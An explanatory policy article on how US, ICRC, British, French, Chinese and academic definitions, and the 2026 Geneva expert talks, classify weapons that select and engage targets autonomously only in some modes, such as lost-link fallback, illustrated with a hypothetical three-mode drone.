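# When a weapon that acts alone only sometimes counts as autonomous: supervised modes, lost links and incapacitated operators

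## What makes a weapon autonomous, and why are part-time cases hard to classify?

An autonomous weapon is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human intervention. Selecting means settling on a particular person or object as the target, and engaging means applying force to it. This definition follows a policy that the US Department of Defense issued in 2012 and updated in 2023, and many governments, campaigners and scholars use a similar one. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), in *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026), adds that the people who use such a weapon will probably not know who or what it will strike, or when, or where.

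Some weapons of this kind are decades old. Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, counted at least 30 countries that had, or were developing, defensive systems with a mode in which the machine fires at incoming rockets or missiles while a human only watches. Since 2014, diplomats in Geneva have discussed lethal autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms with excessively injurious or indiscriminate effects. The easiest weapon to picture in those talks finds and attacks a target by itself, from launch to impact. But many weapons select and engage targets by themselves only when the crew turns on a particular mode, when the radio link drops, or when the operator can no longer act. It is much less clear whether these weapons count as autonomous.

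### The steps of an attack

Autonomy, in its simplest sense, is a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. Scharre and Horowitz point out that the term is meaningless until someone specifies the task. A toaster and a landmine both use simple mechanical switches and work without a human once set. The mine is dangerous because of the task it performs, and a more sophisticated mechanism would not change that.

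Military planners often break an attack into six steps, in rough order: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Finding means noticing something that may be worth attacking, such as a vehicle on a road. Fixing means establishing what it is and exactly where it is. Tracking means following it as it moves. Targeting means deciding to attack it and choosing what to attack it with, engaging means firing, and assessing means checking what the strike did. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, use the sequence to show that one weapon can have a great deal of autonomy at one step and none at another. Some steps also matter more than others. Few people worry about software that keeps a camera on a truck after an officer has identified it, but more worry when the software picks out the truck in the first place.

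Selecting and engaging targets, which the ICRC calls the critical functions, determine which person or object a weapon hits. A machine can fly and navigate alone without selecting a target. *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Boulanin and Verbruggen, 2017) describes a surveillance drone, the MQ-4C Triton, that plans its own route once a human has set the speed, altitude and objective. It also describes aircraft that land themselves and drones that return to base when they lose communication.

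Homing missiles make it harder to say which weapons are autonomous. A homing missile steers itself on to its target in the last part of its flight, which engineers call terminal guidance, and often nobody can recall it. Scharre and Horowitz still do not class it as autonomous, because a person chose the target before firing. They compare two weapons that destroy radars. The American HARM missile has a range of about 90 kilometres and flies at over 1,200 kilometres an hour, so it is in the air for some four and a half minutes. A crew that fired one without a particular radar in mind would waste it. The Israeli Harpy has a top speed of 185 kilometres an hour and a range of 500 kilometres, so it can search an area for more than two and a half hours. Its crew knows only that it will dive on some radar that meets its criteria. A searching weapon of this kind differs from a homing missile in how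 long and how widely it can look, and so in how people use it, but it does not need a better sensor.

The machine's part in selecting a target is usually to compare what its sensors detect with a target profile, a stored description such as a radar signature or a vehicle shape. Boulanin and Verbruggen trace the technique to the 1970s. The systems they surveyed recognised tanks by shape and height, submarines by sound, and missiles by speed or radio emissions. A match with a tank's profile does not establish that the crew is still fighting or that no civilians are nearby. Those systems could not detect civilians near a target, so the people who chose the profile had to allow for that beforehand.

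### Activation and the three loops

The definition of an autonomous weapon depends on the phrase "once activated". Activation is the last human act needed before the weapon can attack. For a Harpy, that act is the launch. For a ship's defensive gun, it is when a sailor switches on the automatic mode, which may be hours before anything comes within range. Everything a person knows and intends about the eventual attack has to be in place by activation, unless someone is still watching and able to intervene.

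A second set of terms, the three loops, describes whether someone is watching. Human Rights Watch's *Losing Humanity* (2012), written with a Harvard Law School clinic, popularised these terms for weapons, though it presented them as already in common use. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only after a person approves the particular target. With a human on the loop, the weapon attacks by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, it attacks by itself and no one can intervene in time.

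Many of the world's known autonomous weapons are meant to operate autonomously only part of the time. Boulanin and Verbruggen sorted 154 military systems with some autonomy in targeting. They found 50 that only advised a human, who decided whether to fire, and 49 that could engage targets without a human's direct involvement. They could not tell whether another 31 could fire by themselves. Most of the 49 were defensive systems with several modes, and crews were meant to use the autonomous mode only when an attack came too fast for a person to respond.

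### A drone with three modes

An imaginary armed drone makes the difficulty easier to handle. It has a camera, a few small missiles and a radio link to an operator on the ground.

The drone normally flies in approval mode. Software marks vehicles on the operator's screen, and the drone fires only after the operator approves a particular one. The operator can also switch it to veto mode. The screen then shows the vehicle the drone is about to attack, and the drone fires after a short delay unless the operator stops it. In lost-link mode, which applies if the radio link fails, the drone can search an area the operator marked out before take-off and attack whatever in it matches a stored target profile.

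Approval mode has a human in the loop. Veto mode has a human on the loop, provided that the delay is long enough for a person to use the veto. Lost-link mode has no human in or on the loop. It is a fallback mode, which is the behaviour a system's settings prescribe when its normal control fails. While the drone is hunting for targets in that mode, it is also in an exceptional autonomous state, because it selects and engages targets by itself only when a stated condition has occurred. Veto mode is not an exceptional autonomous state, because the operator chose it.

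The moment of activation depends on the mode. In approval mode, the last human act is the approval itself, and by then a person has picked the target. In veto mode, it is the flick of the switch. In lost-link mode, it is the launch with the fallback enabled, perhaps hours before the attack, when nobody knew whether the link would fail.

A related problem arises when the pilot of a crewed aircraft faints. Some military aircraft already have a system that takes over the controls when a disoriented pilot is about to hit the ground. This does not make them autonomous weapons, because the system pulls the aircraft up without selecting or firing at a target. But suppose an aircraft also had software that kept attacking radars of a certain type whenever the pilot stopped responding. A human would be on board and no link would have failed, but the pilot would not have decided to hand over control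 and could not take it back.

### Why the same machine gets different answers

A drone may act alone for only part of a flight, although "autonomous" sounds like a fixed property of an object, like its weight. In one flight, the operator approves targets one by one for two hours, and the drone attacks two of them. Then jamming cuts the link for ten minutes. The drone searches its area, finds no matching target, and comes home. It is unclear whether it was an autonomous weapon that day.

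A capability test classifies a weapon by what it can do. By that test the drone is autonomous, and was so even during the two hours of careful approvals. A use test classifies a weapon by how it operates in a given attack. By that test the drone was not autonomous, because a human chose both targets and there was no attack to classify during the ten minutes of jamming. A design test classifies a weapon by what its makers built it to do. If they built in lost-link mode, the drone is autonomous by design. If they built it to always wait for approval and a unit in the field rewrote its software so it could act alone, it is autonomous by the capability test but not by the design test.

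Each of these tests gives awkward results in some cases. Lundgren and Wood object to classifying a weapon by the purpose of a particular deployment, because missile-armed autonomous drones sent out only for reconnaissance would then not be autonomous weapons until their overseers switched them to strike in mid-air. They prefer to separate what a thing is from what people use it as, so a driverless car that an insurgent rams into the gates of a base is a car used as an autonomous weapon. They also find a small problem with the capability test, since a broken weapon cannot, strictly speaking, select or engage anything. For part-time weapons, the bigger problem is that the capability test is too broad, since it counts a drone as autonomous even if its crews have kept lost-link mode locked for its whole service life.

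Treating autonomy as a matter of degree doesn't make the drone easier to classify. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) reports that researchers generally accept autonomy as a spectrum, and that no universally accepted benchmark exists for calling a weapon fully autonomous. But a position in the middle of the spectrum would not describe the drone at any point in its flight. It waits for a person before every shot for nearly all of the flight, and for ten minutes it can fire without waiting for anyone. Boulanin and Verbruggen use the term "sliding autonomy" for systems that move back and forth like this, and they prefer to ask which functions a machine performs alone, and when, rather than label the whole system. That approach is useful to engineers, but lawmakers and procurement officials still have to decide whether their rules apply to the drone.

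### Classification is not control

Whether a weapon meets a definition of autonomy does not settle how much control people have over it. The gun that defends a ship is an autonomous weapon under the American definition when in automatic mode, even though it fires only at objects, its crew watches it in real time, and someone can walk over and disable it. If a tired operator approves every vehicle that the example drone's software marks, spending a second on each, a human is formally in the loop and the drone is not acting autonomously, but the operator contributes very little to the choice of targets.

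Writing human control into the definition replaces this problem with a harder one, because nobody can then classify a weapon without first deciding how much supervision is enough. Human Rights Watch took this approach in 2012, when it counted a weapon as "fully autonomous" if it had a human on the loop whose supervision was too limited to matter.

The standard of control is usually called meaningful human control, the requirement that people, not machines, must in substance govern the use of force. Hardly anyone opposes it, but there is no agreement on what it requires. Scharre and Horowitz complained that one campaign group's minimum standards for it, strictly applied, would ban weapons going back to the catapult. Lundgren and Wood cite the scholar Heather Roff's description of the phrase as a "political concept", meant to bring states to the negotiating table. In Geneva the official wording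 has shifted to "context-appropriate human judgement and control", although Reaching Critical Will, a group that monitors the talks, recorded delegates using both phrases in early 2026. Hepworth and colleagues would replace "control" with "command", arguing that a commander sets aims and limits without steering each action. On that view, the operator who marked out the drone's search area before take-off may have done much of what the standard requires, but someone who thinks control means judging each target will say the operator did not.

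### What depends on the label

A weapon's classification most immediately affects the official approval it needs. Human Rights Watch's *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013) describes the original American policy. Autonomous weapons outside certain permitted uses needed the agreement of two under secretaries of defense and the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, before formal development and again before fielding. The policy exempted weapons that engaged only targets chosen by an operator. It also exempted supervised systems that defended a site or vehicle against sudden or massed attack, so long as those systems did not select people as targets. The example drone's makers can skip the senior review if the drone is classified by its approval mode, but probably not if it is classified by its lost-link mode.

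A treaty would raise the same issue for every state that joined it. In November 2026 the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028, without committing to binding rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). The experts who draft it will also recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The ICRC wants the accord to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest. Which weapons it covered would depend on how the drafters defined autonomy, and campaigners and governments have sometimes defined it differently. Human Rights Watch left supervised defensive systems out of its proposed ban, calling them automatic rather than autonomous, while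 the Pentagon counted them as autonomous and regulated them lightly.

The definition of autonomy also affects what a government can truthfully say about its own weapons. In 2017 the British Ministry of Defence used "autonomous" only for systems able to understand "higher-level intent and direction", and stated that the United Kingdom had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. It has since adopted a less strict definition. Under the old one the statement was true, and it would have been true even for a country with a thousand of the example drones, because a drone can match a target to a stored profile without understanding anyone's intent. Yet in 2015 Scharre and Horowitz had listed the United Kingdom among the countries that had, or were developing, weapons that select and engage targets under human supervision.

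## How do existing definitions treat a weapon that is autonomous only some of the time?

The capability, design and use tests require different evidence. To apply the capability test to the example drone, someone would cut its radio link on a test range and watch what it did. For the design test, they would read the makers' specifications, and for the use test, the log of a particular flight. Governments seldom say which test they mean when they define an autonomous weapon, and some apply more than one. The American rules are unusually detailed and use all three.

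### The American directive

Ashton Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, issued Directive 3000.09 in November 2012 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) replaced the text in January 2023 but kept the core of the definition, under which an autonomous weapon "can select and engage targets" by itself. The word "can" makes this a test of capability, so a drone that waits for approval all day still counts as autonomous if it can attack without approval.

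The definition expressly includes "operator-supervised" weapons, which a person can override but which need no further input to attack. The example drone is therefore autonomous in veto mode, however closely the operator watches it. The 2012 definition, as the Federation of American Scientists quoted it, referred to a "human operator". The 2023 drafters dropped "human" but defined an operator as a person, so the meaning did not change.

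A semi-autonomous weapon, by contrast, "is intended to only engage" individual targets or specific target groups that an operator has selected. Its software may find and track possible targets, rank the selected ones, time the shot and steer the missile, as long as the operator decides what to attack. This definition depends on what the weapon is designed to do, while the definition of an autonomous weapon depends on what it "can" do, so a weapon that is able to attack alone but whose makers mean it to wait for approval satisfies both.

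Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a commentary from July 2026, gives the Altius drones made by the American company Anduril as an example of a weapon that is autonomous only some of the time. The drones can recognise and track targets by themselves, and Anduril has marketed them as having an operator on the loop. But according to a 2023 interview with Anduril's chief executive, an operator must still decide whether to attack each target. The commentary concludes that the Altius may be an autonomous weapon that is reportedly being operated as a semi-autonomous one.

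When a weapon fits both definitions, its intended use determines how much scrutiny it gets. The department's flow chart lets a weapon skip senior review if it is "only intended to be used as a semi-autonomous weapon system". Acquisition officials should document that judgement before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders may not use or modify the weapon in other ways without specific approval, although it retains its autonomous capability.

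The 2023 text also defines a "specific target group" as a discrete group, such as a particular formation of enemy tanks, rather than a model of tank. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*, Scharre (2023), who led the working group that drafted the original directive, considered this the most significant clarification in the new one. Under this definition, the example drone is autonomous in lost-link mode. Its stored target profile describes a type of object, so the drone itself selects the target when it searches its area for a match. It would be semi-autonomous if it only continued towards a truck that the operator had already approved.

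Some cases in between are harder. In a hypothetical from *Just Security*, a brigade launches a swarm of drones at a tank formation spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the drones arrive, the tanks have scattered for cover. It is unclear whether the drones may hunt for them one by one, or whether that would be a new target selection that no human has made.

### One autonomous mode is enough

The 2023 text exempts semi-autonomous weapons from senior review only if they are "without any modes of operation in which they are intended to function" autonomously. The example drone's makers therefore can't avoid review by pointing to its approval mode, as they might have hoped to do under the 2012 rules alone. Unless another exemption applies, a weapon with both semi-autonomous and autonomous modes needs senior approval, no matter how often anyone expects to use the autonomous mode. The vice chairman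 of the Joint Chiefs of Staff has taken over the chairman's role in that approval. The deputy secretary can waive the review in an urgent case, and since 2023 any one of the senior officials involved can request the waiver.

Both versions of the directive also have testing rules that suit a fallback mode. Whenever the software changes, testers must look for new "operating states" and examine how the weapon behaves in each one. If the change affects how the weapon moves from one state to another, they may have to test the whole system again. For the example drone, they would have to test both the switch to lost-link mode and the search that follows it.

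The Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012) required makers to design semi-autonomous weapons on unmanned platforms so that, if communications were degraded or lost, the weapons would not select and engage any target that an authorised operator had not already selected. The 2023 text contains no such rule. Scharre, who annotated the changes he considered most significant, did not mention its removal. Human Rights Watch (2023) described the new directive as revising the policy without radically changing it.

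The removal changes little for a drone built to hunt after losing its link. The old rule allowed such a drone with senior approval, because it fell outside the exemption. It still needs that approval today because it has an autonomous mode.

The removal matters more for a drone that is supposed to wait for approval but might not. In 2012 the directive required its makers to design specifically against that failure. Now they have a general duty to minimise failures, and the glossary lists jamming and degraded communications among the causes. But the glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended attacks to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. A careful engineer would probably still stop the drone from firing at new targets when the link drops, but the directive no longer explicitly requires it.

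In another respect, the new wording is broader, because the rule about modes applies to any weapon system, while the old lost-communications rule applied only to unmanned platforms. The new rule would cover the crewed aircraft whose software keeps attacking radars after the pilot faints.

### Supervised weapons with a distant supervisor

The 2012 exemption for supervised defensive weapons applied only to the local defence of crewed bases, ships and vehicles. Scharre points out that this kept people close to the weapon, so they could shut it down by hand if it malfunctioned.

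The 2023 exemption is wider, though it still excludes weapons that select people as targets. A supervised weapon can now defend a crewed base or ship over a network without being located there. It can also defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels, and this use is not limited to sudden or massed attacks.

This extends the lost-link problem to a class of weapons that used to avoid it. If the supervisor of an automatic gun is 50 kilometres away and the network fails, the gun goes from having a human on the loop to having a human out of the loop without anyone changing its mode. The directive partly addresses this by requiring that an operator-supervised weapon be designed so that operators can stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur", even if the weapon system fails. The directive lists degraded communications as a cause of failure, so a gun that keeps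 firing after losing contact with its supervisor arguably does not meet the definition and should lose the exemption. But readers have to infer this by combining two glossary entries.

All of this wording may soon be out of date, or may be already. On 5 June 2026 a presidential memorandum, NSPM-11, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and review it every year after that, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a report by the think tank CSIS. The deadline was 3 September. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes the task as a rewrite. The American senator Ruben Gallego wrote to the defense secretary about the risks of a rapid update, asking what would protect troops and allies if a revision sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement over the use of force (Gallego 2026).

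A change in targeting doctrine suggests that weapons with a human on the loop might become more common. Bloomberg reviewed an unpublished manual that the Pentagon revised in April 2026. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that the manual describes future systems in which "AI initiates actions with human monitoring", whereas at present a human initiates them. That would move the human from in the loop to on the loop. A Pentagon official responded that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

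### Does an off switch make a weapon non-autonomous?

Under the American definition, a weapon with a working off switch can still be autonomous, though the switch can help a defensive weapon avoid senior review. A weapon with an off switch can also be autonomous under the ICRC's definition, which rests on autonomy in the critical functions. Lundgren and Wood treat the two definitions as versions of one "standard view", on which a weapon is autonomous if it can attack without human input at the time, even if someone is there to switch it off.

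The ICRC's focus on functions helps with the example drone because it identifies the part that matters, the software for selecting targets. It helps less with deciding when the drone counts as autonomous, because that software is on board throughout the flight and also runs in approval mode, where it only makes suggestions.

Other governments have defined autonomous weapons so narrowly that almost any weapon with an off switch is excluded. *A Comparative Analysis of the Definitions of Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Taddeo and Blanchard, 2022) collected 12 definitions that states and international organisations produced between 2012 and 2020. The French text of 2016 describes lethal autonomous weapons as "fully autonomous" systems that do not yet exist, operate with a "total absence of human supervision" and have no communication or control link with the chain of command. This definition excludes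 partially autonomous weapons and any weapon that a commander can switch off by radio.

The Chinese position of 2018 lists five basic characteristics of lethal autonomous weapons:

- enough payload to be lethal;
- no human intervention or control during the entire task;
- no way to terminate the device once it has started;
- indiscriminate effect, which means that it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets;
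- evolution, which means that it learns by itself and expands its abilities beyond what people expect.

A weapon must have all five characteristics to fall within the category, and one with an off switch lacks the third. A drone that chose its own human targets all day would therefore be excluded if someone could recall it. Hardly any commander would want the weapons that remain, and the law already forbids them because indiscriminate attacks are unlawful regardless of the weapon used. In 2011, China's own armed forces had used a much broader definition, covering any weapon that uses AI to pursue, distinguish and destroy enemy targets automatically. The drone would probably meet that definition.

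The French and Chinese texts are hard to apply to lost-link mode, because the example drone's off switch works by radio. The operator can stop the drone while the link is up, but not during the ten minutes of jamming, when it has no supervision and no link to the chain of command. The more natural reading is that both governments were describing machines that nobody could ever call back, but a lawyer could argue that the jammed drone meets the French requirement, and at least the Chinese requirement about termination. Neither text makes clear whether a weapon must be beyond recall permanently or only at the moment it attacks, so it is unclear whether either covers a weapon that is autonomous only some of the time.

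The British definition of 2017 also tested capability, but it set a very high bar by requiring a system to understand higher-level intent. Whether anyone could turn the system off did not matter, so the example drone fails either way, and a machine that understood a commander's intent would pass even with an off switch. The Ministry of Defence softened the definition in 2022, though Lundgren and Wood note that it is still narrower than the standard view. The ministry also repeated that Britain has no armed autonomous aircraft and does not intend to develop any.

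Lundgren and Wood object to the British approach because a definition should not guarantee that the thing it defines does not exist. The same objection applies to the French text, which includes in its description that the weapons do not exist. The objection does not show that the narrow definitions are wrong, since a government can reasonably want a word for machines more advanced than today's.

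### Is human control part of the definition?

The French and Chinese texts make the absence of control part of what autonomy means, and the academic dispute begins with this kind of confusion. Taddeo and Blanchard treat autonomy and human control as separate aspects of a definition, alongside the ability to adapt and the purpose for which people use the weapon. In the definition they propose, an autonomous weapon may operate with a human in, on or out of the loop, so adding a supervisor changes how people control the weapon but not whether it counts as autonomous.

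That suits weapons that are autonomous only some of the time. The example drone can keep one label for the whole flight while the degree of control changes, and officials can debate the control without first revising the definition.

The proposal's other conditions are stricter. An autonomous weapon must be an "artificial agent" that can change its own internal states to pursue a goal without another agent's direct intervention. It "may" also be able to change the rules governing those changes. People must deploy it to exert kinetic force, and for that purpose it must be able to "identify, select or attack" the target by itself.

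Lundgren and Wood criticise nearly every part of this definition. They think "agent" is too demanding, because an agent in the full sense can take responsibility for its choices. They think "kinetic" wrongly excludes electronic and cyber attacks. They also argue that a weapon able to rewrite its own behaviour could never pass the legal review that new weapons require, so adopting the definition would settle the legal debate in advance. This last criticism is too strong, because Taddeo and Blanchard make rule-changing optional and a machine can change its internal state in modest ways. The example drone does so when it detects that the link is dead and switches from approval mode to lost-link mode.

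The word "or" causes a less obvious problem. A drone that only identifies vehicles, and then waits for a person to approve each shot, already does one of the three things by itself. Read literally, the definition makes it an autonomous weapon if it also meets the other conditions. Lundgren and Wood use "and" in their own definition, which excludes drones that need a person to approve each shot.

The example of reconnaissance drones that overseers switch to strike mode in mid-air challenges the purpose clause in Taddeo and Blanchard's definition. They could reply that "purpose" means the general purpose of an armed drone, which is the same on every flight. But their wording ties the purpose to deployment, and a commander who sends drones out only to look has not deployed them to exert force, so the objection succeeds against the definition as written.

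Leaving purpose out of a definition does not settle the lost-link case. When jamming cuts the link, the operator still wants the drone to attack vehicles, but the drone, not the operator, now selects which ones.

### What counts as working properly?

Lundgren and Wood's base definition covers machine-based weapons that, "if properly functioning", can identify, select and engage targets once activated, without human input at the time. They say "machine-based" because the standard view, taken literally, would also cover combat dogs. They add "if properly functioning" so that a broken weapon does not escape regulation.

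They were thinking of faults that take autonomy away, but in lost-link mode the fault switches autonomy on. The difficulty is easiest to see if the example drone has no veto mode, and so acts alone only when its link fails.

If "properly functioning" means that everything works, including the radio, then the drone always waits for approval when it functions properly. On this reading it is not an autonomous weapon, even during ten minutes when it is searching for something to attack. The American glossary gives this reading some support, since it treats jamming as a cause of "failure" and defines failure partly as a loss of intended functionality.

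Alternatively, a weapon functions properly when it does what its designers intended in the conditions it meets. Jamming is then a condition like fog, and a drone that responds by starting its search is working properly. This is the better reading. Lundgren and Wood say that a definition should look to "design architectures and intended functionalities", and the search is an intended function. The other reading would also let makers avoid the definition by building a weapon that starts hunting by itself when its signal drops.

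Even so, the clause leaves room for the argument, and a treaty or procurement rule that borrowed it would be safer with the wording "if functioning as designed, including after any failure its designers planned for". A drone that fired without approval because of a software bug would still not count as autonomous, which seems right. The aircraft with the unconscious pilot is an easier case, because nothing in the machine has failed and its software is doing what its makers intended.

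### The example drone under each definition

Veto mode alone makes the drone autonomous on the standard view, so the table includes a version of the drone without veto mode to show the effect of lost-link mode.

| Definition | Drone with all three modes | Same drone without veto mode | Does a working off switch matter? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Department of Defense, 2023 | Autonomous, needs senior review | Autonomous, needs senior review | Only for the exemption of some defensive weapons |
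| ICRC | Autonomous | Autonomous | No |
| British, 2017 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | No |
| French, 2016 | Not autonomous, though arguable during jamming | Same | Yes |
| Chinese, 2018 | Not autonomous | Not autonomous | Yes |
| Taddeo and Blanchard | Autonomous if sent out to attack | Same | No |
| Lundgren and Wood | Autonomous | Autonomous, unless a lost link counts as a malfunction | No |

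None of these definitions depends only on how a weapon is used. The French text comes closest, if jamming can change whether a weapon counts as autonomous, and Taddeo and Blanchard's purpose clause also considers use. Lundgren and Wood keep the word "can" but rely on a weapon's design to decide what counts as a working weapon. The text that government experts agreed in Geneva in 2026 is also worded in terms of what a weapon can do.

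### Choosing a test

An advantage of the capability test is that it does not require anyone to trust the owner. An inspector with access to the drone can find out what it does when the link goes down, without relying on the brochure. Capability also matters more than past use to the people who might be in the drone's path, because crews could start using a mode they have never used before.

The standard view, which classifies a weapon by what it can do, covers too much. Lundgren and Wood observe that it includes missile interceptors and even landmines, which the American directive has to exclude by name, and that it could extend to chatbots that pick out foreign civilians online and send them propaganda. If a drone already recognises vehicles and fires missiles, a small software update may be all it needs to fire without approval. Unless "can" is limited, for example to what the drone can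 do with the software now installed, nearly every modern armed drone will count as autonomous.

A design test gives a more stable answer, because the label does not change when the weapon breaks down or its mission changes. Officials can also apply the test before the weapon exists, when they can still have the lost-link mode removed. But the test relies on a statement of what the weapon was designed to do, usually from the maker or the buyer. *Just Security* describes the dispute over the Kargu-2, a Turkish attack drone. Its manufacturer, STM, states that a human operator is meant to carry out its precision strikes in full. A 2021 United Nations report described the drone's use in Libya against convoys and retreating forces without a data connection to an operator, and some analysts concluded that it had been fully autonomous there. STM disputes this. A design test based on the company's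 description would give the same answer whatever happened in Libya.

The use test classifies a weapon by how it operates in a particular attack, so it does not count a weapon as autonomous if the force using it keeps the autonomous mode locked. *Just Security* similarly argues, in discussing the Altius, that a weapon's autonomy depends partly on the choice to let it act alone. On this test, however, a weapon's classification can change during a single flight. For the example drone, enemy jamming would determine when that happened, and no official could have known the classification when approving the purchase.

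The 2023 directive uses capability to decide which weapons are autonomous and intended use to decide which of them can skip senior review. This is close to a sensible division, but the word "intended" in the exemption for semi-autonomous weapons leaves a gap. If a maker leaves a lost-link mode in the software but says that nobody is meant to turn it on, the weapon arguably has no mode in which it is "intended to function" autonomously, so it can skip senior review. Replacing "intended" with "able" would close the gap, but two under secretaries and the vice chairman would then also have to review the Altius and any other drone that waits for human approval only because of its settings.

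## What did states agree in Geneva in 2026, and does it cover a rarely used mode?

On 4 September 2026, government experts in Geneva agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons. Hours earlier, their chair had put on record that the description depends on what a weapon is capable of doing. On that reading, it covers a weapon even if crews hardly ever use the mode that qualifies it. But the description excludes a weapon when the people behind an attack have chosen the specific target themselves, so it can cover the example drone in one attack and not in the next.

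The experts met under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Their mandate was to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which meant drafting material for an agreement that might or might not become law. Robert in den Bosch, the Dutch ambassador who chaired the group, revised a "rolling text" between rounds. According to a United Nations transcript, he told the convention's parties the following week that the group had met formally for 30 days over three years. It worked by consensus, so a single government could hold up any sentence. The group's final report creates no legal obligations. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists it as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3.

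### From December to June

In September 2025, the draft covered weapons and components that "can select and engage a target" without a human user intervening, according to Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*. The chair had dropped the verb "identify" in May but restored it in December. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), Aurel Sari, a professor of international law, argued against including it. He pointed out that people and machines share the work of identifying a target, because someone has to build the target profile and decide how close a match must be. If a weapon counts as autonomous only when it does all three things by itself, a government could cite a small human contribution to one of them and say that its weapon is not autonomous. The chair was still using all three verbs on 4 September.

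The December draft of GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) stated that a weapon still counts as autonomous if a human operator "sets the parameters of the target(s)". That wording would cover the example drone in lost-link mode. The draft made no exception for targets that people had chosen individually.

By June 2026, it had one. *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Sari, 2026) quotes the main clause of the newer text, which describes components that "can identify, select, and engage a target", so long as no "human operating the system" intervenes. A subparagraph excluded weapons for which people had determined the specific target. The chair included this text in the draft report he circulated in July, and the experts began their last week of talks with it on 31 August.

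### "Can" or "to"

Several delegations disliked the phrase "functionally integrated", which the draft used for the weapon's components. At the end of the first day the chair offered a replacement that dropped the word "can", in which the components "operate together to identify, select and engage" a target with lethal force.

Saying that components can select and engage targets describes an ability, whether or not anyone uses it, while saying that they operate together to do so describes their purpose or what they are doing now. For nearly all of the example drone's service life, its camera, software and radio work together to show vehicles to an operator. Its owner could therefore argue that, except in an emergency, they do not operate together to attack anything on their own.

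The United Kingdom proposed keeping "can". Germany, Norway, Canada, Japan, Belgium and South Africa supported it on 1 September, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript. Several of them were thinking about lethality. Another subparagraph keeps a weapon inside the description even if someone uses it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment, and Norway argued that this subparagraph would have no real effect without "can". The same logic applies to part-time autonomy. If a weapon that can kill still fits the description when its crew only shoots at radars, then a weapon that can act alone should still fit it when its crew approves every shot.

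Israel preferred "to" because it tied the components more clearly to the functions that characterise the system. Ireland had already opposed a stronger version, "designed to", on the first afternoon, calling it another loophole, according to that session's transcript (United Nations, 2026). The transcripts are generated from the audio by software and are not official records. The one containing Israel's remarks shows "to" as "two".

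On 3 September, the chair asked delegations to leave the paragraph alone because he was "still doing some thinking" (United Nations, 2026). He settled the matter the next day by reading an understanding into the record of a formal session. The wording had become "is capable of", and he explained that these words "govern the whole of what follows, including the manner of engagement". He said the description does not depend on the purpose a system was designed for or "on its primary function", and that the group had considered proposals of that kind but had not adopted them (United Nations, 2026).

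The remark about primary function matters most for a rarely used mode. Even a design test would cover the example drone's lost-link mode. But a text that depended on a weapon's main job would have excluded the drone, because hunting alone is plainly not its main job.

The chair's understanding carries less weight than wording in the paragraph itself would. He invited comments on it, and only Türkiye spoke, saying that it would not discuss paragraph 25. Nobody contradicted him, which will help anyone who later relies on his statement. He did not address harder cases, such as a mode that a unit has locked or one that the drone would gain from a small software update.

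Even so, some governments had changed their positions considerably. France had earlier reserved the term for machines with no human supervision at all. On 31 August, according to a United Nations (2026) transcript, it supported a broad and technologically neutral description, which it said covers systems that, once activated, can select a target and fire without human intervention. Britain, which in 2017 had asked for a machine that understands higher-level intent, now defended the word "can". China also joined the consensus, although its 2018 list had required that nobody be able to stop the weapon.

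### Targets that people have already chosen

The exclusion depends on what people have decided rather than on what the system can do. In the wording Italy read out on 31 August, with an addition by the chair, a system falls outside the description when "the personnel planning, deciding upon or carrying out the attack" have settled on "the specific target or specific group of targets" for it to engage. This is meant to exclude ordinary guided weapons, such as a homing missile fired at a ship the crew has chosen.

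Much of the argument was about groups of targets. Under the sentence before the exclusion, a weapon still fits the description if people have only determined a set of potential targets. Pakistan thought the exclusion conflicted with this. Its delegate argued that soldiers in practice define groups of targets by their characteristics, so if a group defined that way counts as a specific group, the exclusion cancels the sentence before it and the description "captures very little". Pakistan most wanted the description to cover a munition that is sent against a category of objects over a wide area and a long time and chooses its own engagements. The example drone behaves much like this in lost-link mode.

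The ICRC shared the worry and asked for "group of specific targets", so that each object in the group would have to be specific. Bangladesh agreed. The chair had chosen the other word order because mentioning a group would be unnecessary if every member had to be an individual target. Russia accepted the chair's version and rejected the ICRC's.

Norway concluded that the exclusion in the chair's version would apply to one highly individual target, such as an enemy vehicle with a particular licence plate, or to one group whose members belong together because they are in the same place at the same time, such as "that convoy of enemy tanks moving down that road". Nobody would need to have singled out each tank. But if an operator chose enemy combatants A, B and C in different parts of the battlefield, the exclusion would not apply and the weapon would fall within the description.

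The chair's understanding of 4 September gave Pakistan and the ICRC most of what they wanted but did not use their wording. It treats a group as specific if the personnel themselves have determined it, such as "a particular formation". If people name only a category or class, and the system works out which objects within it to attack, the weapon still counts as autonomous. This is very close to the American directive's definition of a "specific target group".

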